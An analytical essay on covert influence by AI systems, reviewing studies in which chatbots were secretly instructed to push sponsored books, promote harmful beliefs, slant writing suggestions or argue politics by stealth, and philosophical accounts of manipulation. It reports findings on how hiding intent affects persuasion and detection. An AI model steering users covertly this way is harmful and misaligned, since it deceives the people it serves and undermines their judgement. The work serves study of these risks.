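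An altered photograph of the soup could stay on the app's screen for as long as the user liked, so the limit on how briefly a phone can flash a picture wouldn't matter. But the experiments provide very little evidence about whether it would sell soup. The paired pictures were identical apart from the changes, so people had nothing else to go on, while someone choosing dinner is also influenced by prices, hunger and habit. Veerabadran and colleagues did not test any practical use. They also leave open whether such changes can alter an impression like a politician's trustworthiness, which would matter far more than a slight resemblance to a cat.

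### Yeung's hypernudge

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2016) treats personalising and repeating, the loop's fifth and sixth steps, as central to what is new about nudging with data. Yeung compares a speed hump, which slows everyone, including ambulances, with Google Maps. Google Maps also leaves the driver free to do as she likes, but it tracks her car and the traffic, and if she ignores a suggestion, it works out a new one from wherever she is.

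In Yeung's account, a hypernudge keeps changing in response to the person's own behaviour and circumstances and to trends across the whole population of users. It also sends data back to the designer, who can store them and use them for something else. Yeung calls nudges of this kind "extremely powerful and potent", and adds that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change at Facebook can reach millions of people.

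The case for personalisation is weaker than one might expect, because it helps only when different people have different best options. If a menu works very well on students and only fairly well on pensioners, but is still the best menu for both, the company gains nothing by treating them separately. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) introduces a way to measure the gain from personalising over giving everybody the single best option. The test was applied to a trial in which 199,517 online students received various nudges to finish their courses, such as a prompt to make a plan. Choosing the nudge to suit the student raised completion by an estimated 0.18%, give or take 0.26%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Personalising jokes clearly helped, raising ratings by 0.134 on a five-point scale.

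The likely reasons are that people's taste in jokes really does differ, and that the software had 90 earlier ratings from each person, compared with six facts about each student. An app that knows what someone has eaten for the past year is in a good position to guess which dish she will like. Guessing which persuasive tactic will work on her looks more like the students' case. (The disputed study of make-up adverts matched to personality is evidence the other way.)

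Personalising also leaves less data for each estimate. Dividing the million users into a hundred types leaves 10,000 people in each type, or 500 for each of the twenty menus. The typical error is then about 1.3 points, nearly as large as the advantage the software is meant to detect. As Li and Brunskill point out, a personalised policy learned from limited data can do worse than giving everybody the same option.

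Language models may change this, since they can tailor a message from a written description of someone without first testing it on thousands of similar people. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, ran a trial with 233 students in Beijing dormitories. Some received a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. Others also received personalized suggestions from a language model, updated each week using their meter readings and earlier messages. This second group used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room each day than students who received a plain text report. Their hot water use also fell, but that could be due to chance. No group received generic suggestions, so the benefit may have come from getting practical advice at all. The students had also agreed to take part and could read everything they were sent.

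The choice contest provides the best evidence among these experiments that continual updating adds influence. Some entries fixed their rewards in advance, while others adjusted them after each player's choices. The winning program was responsive and beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points, though the two were also based on different ideas. Fixed schedules can also work. In the key-pressing task, the adversary had no information about how the current participant was responding, yet it still produced extra errors.

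Results from large health apps are harder to interpret. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports a 12-week trial in which 84,764 users received daily personalised nudges to exercise and walked 6.17% more than people who received none. This shows that the method can run at scale, but daily reminders to walk may increase walking even if they aren't personalised.

Scale is the best-supported difference, though not quite for the reason Yeung gives. Influence already reached millions of people without learning systems. The American nudge units' trials covered 23 million with letters and emails. Wide reach also doesn't make an influence strong. Facebook's experiment with the mood of people's feeds, one of Yeung's own examples, changed about one word in a thousand in their posts. "Extremely powerful" fairly describes the combined effect a small push can have across a population, but the evidence doesn't support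 it as a description of the effect on any one person.

Greater scale lets an influencer find smaller effects. A cafeteria manager with 300 customers a day who wanted to test twenty layouts on 10,000 people each would need nearly two years, and by then the food, prices and customers would all have changed. She would never discover an advantage of 1.5 points, so she could never exploit one deliberately. An app with a million users a day could collect the same data in a few hours.

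## Can conversational AI steer people without their noticing?

A food-ordering app's assistant, unlike a menu, can tailor its reasons for recommending a dish to what the user says. If she says she wants a light dinner, it can tell her that the soup is lighter than it sounds and mention in passing that the salad comes with a lot of dressing. She reads every word of this, but may not notice that the assistant would have found a reason to recommend the soup whatever she had said.

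Researchers have tried using chatbots to steer several thousand people without their noticing, and the results look contradictory. The chatbots had a large effect on which book people picked but almost none on what they thought about an economic policy.

### Picking a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used a search page and others used a chatbot. In both cases, the software marked a random fifth of the books it found as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

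The search page listed sponsored books first. One version of the chatbot also showed them first but described every book neutrally. In three other versions, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. They did not tell participants about this in the first, warned them beforehand and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored" in the second, and also instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing in the third.

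| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (may be chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
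| Persuasion with instruction to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them raised that share by 34 percentage points. Each chatbot user got one of five models at random (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), and results did not differ significantly between models within each version of the chatbot.

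The labels lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which could be chance. But the data are also compatible with a drop of about ten points, so they do not show that labels have no effect. The labelled and concealed versions ran in February 2026, a few weeks after the others and with newly recruited people, which makes comparisons between the two batches slightly less secure. Still, more than half of the people who were warned and could see the labels chose a promoted book.

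To measure detection accuracy, the researchers asked people after the task whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and asked those who said yes to point out the favoured books. Anyone who said no scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% said yes, and 80.1% of the books they pointed to were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. When the chatbot was hiding its intent, 14.6% said yes, so most people reported noticing nothing in either case.

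The labelled version casts some doubt on this measure, because people who were shown the word "Sponsored" still scored only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. If so, the question measured whether people thought the advice was slanted, and some who said no may have known that a book was on promotion. In any case, a single question asked afterwards is a weak test of awareness.

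In the transcripts, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly any of the others. They also tied sponsored books to the user's own tastes much more often. They rarely made things up. They tended to add caveats to the other books or describe them briefly and flatly, and these two tactics were the most strongly linked with users choosing a sponsored book. The links may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have added caveats when users were already wavering. But they suggest that playing down the alternatives could steer users more than praising the sponsored product.

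After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences could be due to chance. (The researchers later couldn't deliver the eBooks and paid participants the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.) Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction", since people would readily have given up books they had merely been pressured into choosing. This is decent evidence that the steered readers were no less happy with their books than anyone else. "Conviction" seems too strong, though, when about two-thirds of participants gave up a book for a dollar and the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40.

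The researchers then explained the experiment, told people which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

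### Advice with a hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with stakes closer to those of everyday advice. In it, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talked to GPT-4o about a practical question of their choice, such as whether to start investing. Some chatbots had a hidden incentive to push a harmful belief, for example that investing more money is generally good even when the risk is high. Others had a hidden but benign aim, or no hidden aim.

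People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by an average of about 16 points. That average counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it reflects how unsettled these beliefs were more than manipulation. A better measure of manipulation is the effect of a harmful incentive, which roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief.

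Shen and colleagues also ran the conversations through several existing tests for manipulative or deceptive language. Almost none of the scores predicted how far people's beliefs had moved. An earlier experiment that they cite, by Sabour and colleagues, may help explain this. In that experiment, a chatbot given only a covert objective influenced people nearly as much as one also given explicit psychological tactics. A chatbot with a hidden goal may therefore not need language that looks manipulative to influence people.

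### Sentences that finish themselves

A writing assistant can influence people who never asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had set the assistant to favour one side.

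People with an assistant favourable to social media were about twice as likely to argue for social media as those writing alone, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so laziness alone doesn't explain the effect. Their opinions also shifted, by about a fifth of a standard deviation for each assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

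Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

One weakness was that Jakesch and colleagues had to estimate people's original opinions by asking about them at the end. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues corrected this in a follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Its two experiments involved 2,582 people in all (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

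In one experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose AI assistant made suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point more favourable to them, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. The effect also appeared among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion.

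In the other, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone didn't change. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

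Telling people about the bias did not reduce the shift, though Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected a warning to help. They told some people before the task and others straight after it, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better in other studies. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT set up to change their minds. It was less persuasive when people had read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made people less likely to copy a biased AI's mistakes when classifying things, though in one of the three experiments people kept following its wrong suggestions for as long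 as it advised them. Perhaps people become wary when they hear that a chatbot favours their political opponents, but not when they hear about "bias". It may also be easier to resist a chatbot's argument than a phrase that AI suggests in the middle of one's own sentence.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted AI assistant, and played back a recording of each session as they talked. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. Here, a suggestion appeared when they paused for a second or two, often before they had finished thinking, and they started judging whether they agreed with it instead. One said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

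Many participants accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, or didn't disagree, and then adapted it to their own experience. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". A few noticed the slant, but most felt in control because they could delete what they didn't like.

Their feeling of control was partly accurate, because they did decide on each sentence. But like the shopper comparing stockings, they were judging only what someone had put in front of them.

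Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant suggested a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the final post, even in the parts that people typed themselves. Some of this correlation must come from the writer influencing the assistant, because an assistant that continues a writer's text will tend to suggest whatever she is already writing about.

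### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All these people had come to shop, ask for advice or write about a set subject, so the chatbot never had to bring the subject up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what happens when the chatbot raises the subject itself.

Researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against whatever the user thought about universal basic income, which pays everybody a regular sum with no conditions. The chatbot could raise the subject only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation, and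 only in a sentence or two. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The eight-week stealth campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the participants had voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have swung the result by 21 percentage points. The stealth campaign would have swung it by one point, which could be due to chance.

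Much of the difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everybody's home page, which raised the figure to 60%. The chatbot brought up the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Yet rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the campaign affected only the people who had such a conversation, their average shift was

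0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

A lack of openings to raise the argument accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference. People whose earlier chats suggested they would offer many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people expected to offer few, but they were no more persuaded.

The argument was also much shorter in the stealth conversations. The sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical one, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Timing also favored the overt conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, while some in the stealth group had last heard the argument weeks before. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated shift for those it reached was 0.14. They weren't randomly selected, so this only hints that how recently people heard the argument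 matters. The researchers dropped a planned follow-up survey because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

Before the main experiment, the same researchers had run a test in which the chatbot didn't have to find an opening to raise its subject. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly disappeared after nine. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and the subject was different, so the results are not directly comparable with those for basic income. But the initial effect is about five times that of the stealth campaign, and close to what Jakesch and colleagues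 found with their writing assistant. A hidden slant seems to have a moderate effect on people who are already discussing the subject.

### Why the book buyers moved and the voters didn't

The figures of 61.2% and 0.034 standard deviations don't really measure the same thing. A person choosing a book has to pick one. If she likes five about equally, a slight change in how one sounds can determine her choice, and the experiment records a complete switch. A voter asking for help with a household budget isn't deciding anything about basic income, and a passing remark gives her no reason to start. A small change in preference could therefore produce a large percentage in the book experiment and almost no change on an attitude scale.

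Firm opinions probably matter too, but less than one might expect. Few people have a settled view about which unfamiliar novel to read next, whereas the voters had at least told the researchers where they stood. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because most Americans haven't thought much about it, and one openly persuasive conversation changed similar people's views a lot. The stealth effect was also no smaller among people with stronger views. Firm opinions may explain some of the difference between books and politics, but not the difference between stealth and open argument on the same policy. Velez and colleagues expect stealth to do even worse on a more polarised issue, which is plausible, though they didn't test one.

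The cases differ more sharply in how often the assistant has an opportunity to steer. Every conversation with a shopping assistant is about what to buy. On the voters' chatbot service, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. Suppose the noodle company wanted its users to oppose a tax on food delivery. Its assistant could recommend soup to every user every evening, but it might wait months for a user to say anything that led naturally to tax.

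A chatbot could bring up a subject regardless of what the user asked about. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into many unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments, and people around the world noticed.

A chatbot can also suggest a subject, rather than wait for the user to raise it or bring it up abruptly. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 people. Users followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed in 18.3% of exchanges and passed one up in 24.6%, so they took up about 43% of its suggestions. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost half over the period. These were ordinary suggestions about where to take the conversation, and users would surely accept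 an offer to discuss delivery taxes less often. But the voters' home page showed that a few prompts can make a subject come up much more often, and the company that runs a chatbot decides what it prompts people to discuss.

### What hiding costs

In the book experiment, instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced its persuasive effect by about three-fifths. Compared with merely showing sponsored books first, undisguised persuasion raised their share of choices by 34 percentage points, and hidden persuasion raised it by 14.

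Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced detection by almost exactly the same proportion as it reduced persuasion. Compared with a neutral chatbot, detection accuracy rose by 14 points when the chatbot persuaded freely and by 6 when it hid its intent. In the transcripts, chatbots told to hide their intent used fewer caveats, flattered the user's tastes less often and described rival books more fairly. These and other changes in their language statistically account for over 90% of the lost persuasion, so the chatbots seem to have hidden their persuasion mainly by persuading less.

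The experiment with voters showed a similar pattern. The stealth approach was about a tenth as persuasive as the overt conversation, and the increase in people's suspicion that the chatbot was trying to persuade them was about a twelfth as large. The comparison is rough, since one group rated eight weeks of use and the other a single chat. Neither experiment found a way to hide influence without weakening it.

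Even the faint suspicion made the stealth group slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, though they used and trusted it as much as anyone else. Open argument might put people off more. Velez and colleagues also generated overtly persuasive replies to the same opening messages, and a program trained to predict which replies people prefer predicted that they would prefer the stealthy reply in 67% of cases.

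How much a company would hide therefore depends on what it stands to lose. A political campaign run through a popular chatbot could cause a scandal if even a few users noticed, so it would have to be subtle, and in this experiment subtle persuasion had almost no effect. A bookshop would risk much less, so it could have its chatbot push sponsored titles hard, with no instruction to be discreet, and more than three-quarters of customers would say they had noticed nothing.

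## Is influence that goes unnoticed manipulation?

A bookshop chatbot that pushes sponsored titles on customers without their noticing seems to manipulate them. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone until they give in also seems to manipulate them, although they notice the nagging. Philosophers have struggled to find a definition of manipulation that covers both cases.

They mostly agree on the borders. Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry revised in March 2026, lists ten tactics from the territory in between, among them guilt trips, exaggeration, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. Some of these trick the target, while others put pressure on her. (Robert Noggle,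 who wrote the entry, defends one of the rival accounts but sets out the objections to it.)

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, such as a common bias or a passing mood. Elsewhere they say that only the hiddenness is strictly necessary, and that manipulators achieve it by exploiting weaknesses.

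Susser and colleagues argue for this with two cases. In one, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and friends who want company parade martinis in front of you. In the other, you plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Friends who know you worry about your weight share articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting you to see them. You read the articles and stay sober. These friends led you to a better decision, but if you found out why they had shared the articles, you would probably feel manipulated. In the martini case, you knew what your friends were doing and could resist or give in. Susser and colleagues conclude that awareness makes the difference. Someone unaware of an influence can't weigh it as she would other considerations, and she may act on another person's reasons while thinking they are her own.

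In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) thinks that hiding the intent behind a message is enough for manipulation, even if its content is visible. The distinction between content and intent comes from the philosopher Radim Bělohrad. Flashing pictures of diseased lungs during a film, too briefly for anyone to see, hides both. Printing similar pictures on cigarette packets hides neither, because anyone can tell that the government wants people to quit. A tobacco company that pays social media influencers to include its products in their posts hides only its intent, which is still manipulation by Cohen's standard. By the same standard, the food-ordering app's assistant manipulates a user who thinks its advice is impartial, even if she reads every word.

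### Guilt trips and road markings

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter Janice that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes on holiday to New York. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. His tactic may be obvious to her. In Klenk's online example, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, starts to see adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

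Susser and colleagues reply to cases like Janice's that if she couldn't resist the pressure, her father coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. This division is too simple. Janice could have gone to New York, so nobody forced her, but saying she acted on a bad reason leaves out that her father made her feel guilty because he expected it to work. Susser and colleagues are at least consistent, since they also judge that Uber isn't manipulating drivers when it tells them they are a few dollars short of an arbitrary goal. That message is neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if the company secretly matched those goals to drivers' bills.

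Klenk's other main argument is weaker. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating him once the buyer sees through it. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the victim's reaction, and could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining the salesmen. But many ordinary concepts depend on the victim's reaction. If a gunman's target ducks, the gunman has attempted murder but not committed it, and this doesn't put murder victims at fault for failing to duck. Susser and colleagues can likewise say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

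So hiddenness probably isn't necessary for manipulation, and it doesn't seem to be sufficient either. Road engineers sometimes paint stripes across the road before a dangerous bend, spacing them closer and closer together so that drivers feel they are speeding up and brake. A host dims the lights before dinner, and the guests relax and stay longer. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation and whose influence the patient doesn't attend to. None of these people seems to be a manipulator, even if nobody notices what they do.

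Susser and colleagues can answer most of this because they use "hidden" in a special sense. The influencer must intend to hide the influence, and the target must be unable to become aware of it easily, perhaps because it violates an assumption that people can normally rely on. Drivers are right to assume that road markings are there for safety, and guests are right to assume that a host wants them to be comfortable. But if the public learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put frightening pictures on cigarette packets, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, people would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures hadn't changed.

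This reply saves the account by changing the test from whether people notice an influence to whether they would be badly wrong about it if they stopped to think. A host who dims the lights because he is about to ask his guests for money is a harder case than the ordinary host, even though the lighting is the same. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define AI manipulation, treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

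### What happens to the target's reasoning

Another common idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad, depending on how strictly it is read. On the strict reading, people act without their reasoning playing any part. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as Vicary said it did, but almost nothing else would. Even the ten tactics on the encyclopedia's list would be excluded, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do. The loose reading counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, including dressing up for a job interview and showing people a photograph of a crash to stop them from texting at the wheel.

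Neither reading fits chatbots. In the book experiment, they steered people by giving them things to think about, such as a caveat about a rival title. The philosopher Massimo Renzo describes this better. In his view, a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons, rather than disabling it, so that she responds to them badly. Whether she responds badly depends on which reasons count. A hungry person has one reason to order the tastiest dish, another to order the healthiest, and a third to choose quickly and eat.

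Noggle's account is more definite about what goes wrong. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs, groundless suspicions and a jealousy that the facts don't justify. The account also covers smaller cases, such as the app's assistant calling the salad "also available". The statement isn't false, but it directs the user's attention away from everything good about the salad.

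Nagging is a problem for this account, because a teenager who nags her parents for a phone isn't tricking them. In a 2025 book, Noggle therefore widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counted weakness of will as a mistake. The wider account covers parents who give in against their better judgement. But some parents may calmly decide that buying the phone is worth it for a quiet house. Although their daughter nagged them into it, they made no mistake, so the wider account doesn't cover their case.

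The friends who posted articles about calories pose the opposite problem. If the articles were accurate and your worry about your weight was reasonable, you made no mistake, so either your friends didn't manipulate you or manipulation doesn't require mistakes. Intuitions about this case probably vary a good deal, and someone who feels only grateful to the friends will find Noggle's account more attractive.

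Sunstein, co-inventor of the nudge, wants to regulate manipulation. His *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) calls an action manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's capacity to think a choice over. Cohen objects that the word "sufficiently" leaves too much to the judgement of whoever applies the definition. Klenk adds that many influences, such as the host's lighting, are not meant to engage deliberation at all and are harmless.

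*Defining Manipulation* (2025) uses slightly different wording, defining manipulation as influence that does not "respect" that capacity. This makes it easier to exclude the road markings, which don't invite drivers to deliberate but are hardly disrespectful to them. However, "respect" is a moral word, so identifying manipulation requires first deciding how people ought to be treated.

Sunstein's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from unobjectionable nudges and also covers AI and dark patterns. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify what governments should regulate. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) argues for a moral right against manipulation but warns that a general legal right could be vague and too broad. Sunstein would start by prohibiting the most egregious practices,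 because he thinks some manipulators are in effect thieves. Covert influence is prominent among the worse cases in his *Epilogue*, but he doesn't make it part of the definition of manipulation. One of his reasons is that it is unclear how much an influencer would have to reveal, for example whether a government that prints a frightening picture on a cigarette packet must also explain the psychology of fear.

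### Careless influence

Klenk's own account shifts attention from the target to the influencer. On this view, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

1. The influencer aims to get another person to do, think or feel something, by some method.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A useful check for manipulation is to ask whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use of the app, whatever the effect on people's understanding, but not if the designers would have dropped them had they failed to show people why they might want to meditate.

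Klenk's account treats open and hidden tactics the same way. Janice's father is careless in Klenk's sense because he picked the line about being sick with fear for its effect on her, and so is an advertiser who hides a picture in a film. Both would still be careless if the target happened to guess what they were doing.

But the account covers far too much if "manipulative" is a criticism. Most shopkeepers arrange their windows to sell things, without much thought about whether the display reveals anyone's reasons for buying. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with small children. Even so, the road engineers seem to count as manipulative too. They choose the stripes because they slow cars down, and would presumably choose them even if no driver learned anything from them. The harmless cases that are a problem for the hidden-influence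 account are no easier for this one to handle.

A broad standard for manipulation might suit software better than it suits people. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. Careless wording in an app also reaches far more people than a careless remark in a shop or restaurant.

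### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

In the twenty-menu example, nobody at the company knows why menu 14 sells more soup, and the software that selected it has no concept of soup. If menu 14 works by making an expensive dish look cheap, has anyone manipulated the customers? The answer also matters legally, because the EU restricts techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires a manipulator who means to hide the influence. Others require much less. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, but she isn't aware that she is. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that a person aims to get their way and is reckless about the means. Small children can also behave manipulatively before they can make an elaborate plan.

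A definition of manipulation that ignores intention is too broad, because it would mean that hot weather manipulates people into buying ice cream. But if manipulation always requires a human who intends the trick, a company could avoid the charge by having software search for tricks and deliberately avoiding learning what it found. Some philosophers compromise by saying that software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only similar to manipulation.

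Computer scientists have tried to replace intention with something they could test for. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, build on a framework by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023), which has four dimensions:

- **Incentives:** whether the system gains by changing people. For example, a recommender system may score better if its users become more predictable.
- **Intent:** whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system doesn't have to think as a person does, but this excludes effects that are mere chance.
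- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of what the system is doing to them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves them worse off.

The company's software clearly has the incentive, because its score rises with every bowl of soup sold. Intent is a matter of degree. A bandit algorithm shows menu 14 because its records link that menu to more sales, which is very limited planning, with no model of why people buy. The trained adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues comes closer to intent, since it timed its rewards according to what a player was likely to do next. A chatbot instructed to sell soup may write out its plan.

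Yue and colleagues tested 13 language models in 1,000 invented situations, such as helping someone choose a purchase. Each conversation was scored for 15 manipulative strategies, based on the tested model's private reasoning as well as its replies. Yue and colleagues define manipulation as covert, yet one of their strategies is emotional blackmail, which usually works only if the target notices the threat. Of the 15 strategies, it was the most strongly associated with the user's loss of independent judgement (a correlation of −0.81). The language model GPT-4o played the user and did most of the scoring, so this is weak evidence of how people would react. But it does suggest that researchers who define manipulation as covert find it hard to exclude open pressure.

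Definitions of manipulation in AI research still mostly centre on hiddenness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing chatbots' tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that the system hides from them. This definition adds Cohen's point about intent to the account of Susser and colleagues. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list "influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use, alongside criminal content and cyberattacks. That category fits a propagandist using a chatbot, but it fits Menu 14 less easily, because nobody involved needs to be malicious.

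One could also consider the people who built and deployed the software rather than the software's mind. They decided what it should maximise, and they kept the profits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to stop it from manipulatively influencing people. This is close to Baron's recklessness and Klenk's carelessness, and it fits the soup company well. The company wanted sales and could have run further tests to learn why menu 14 worked, but it didn't run them.

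The case is less clear when designers take care and the system finds a trick anyway. Customers may then have a complaint even though nobody was careless. If someone at the company later discovers the trick and leaves it running, that person may be at fault.

Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them couldn't understand cause and effect, let alone what makes something a reason. Bandit algorithms still can't. But a current language model can explain why a particular person might or might not want soup, so the important question is whether the company rewards it for explaining those reasons or for selling soup.

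### Back to the soup

The table applies five accounts to the four versions of the app. It treats the company as the influencer. It also assumes that each version works, and that the company wanted sales but never checked how the system got them.

| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Bypassing reason (strict reading) | Trickery (Noggle) | Too little respect for deliberation (Sunstein) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
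|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Flashed image | Yes | Yes | Unclear: craving soup when hungry is hardly a mistake | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Music | Only if she is wrong about why it is playing | Perhaps | Probably not | Borderline | Yes |
| (c) Menu order | Yes, if she thinks it shows what is popular | No: she still compares dishes | Yes, if she thinks it shows what is popular | Borderline | Yes |
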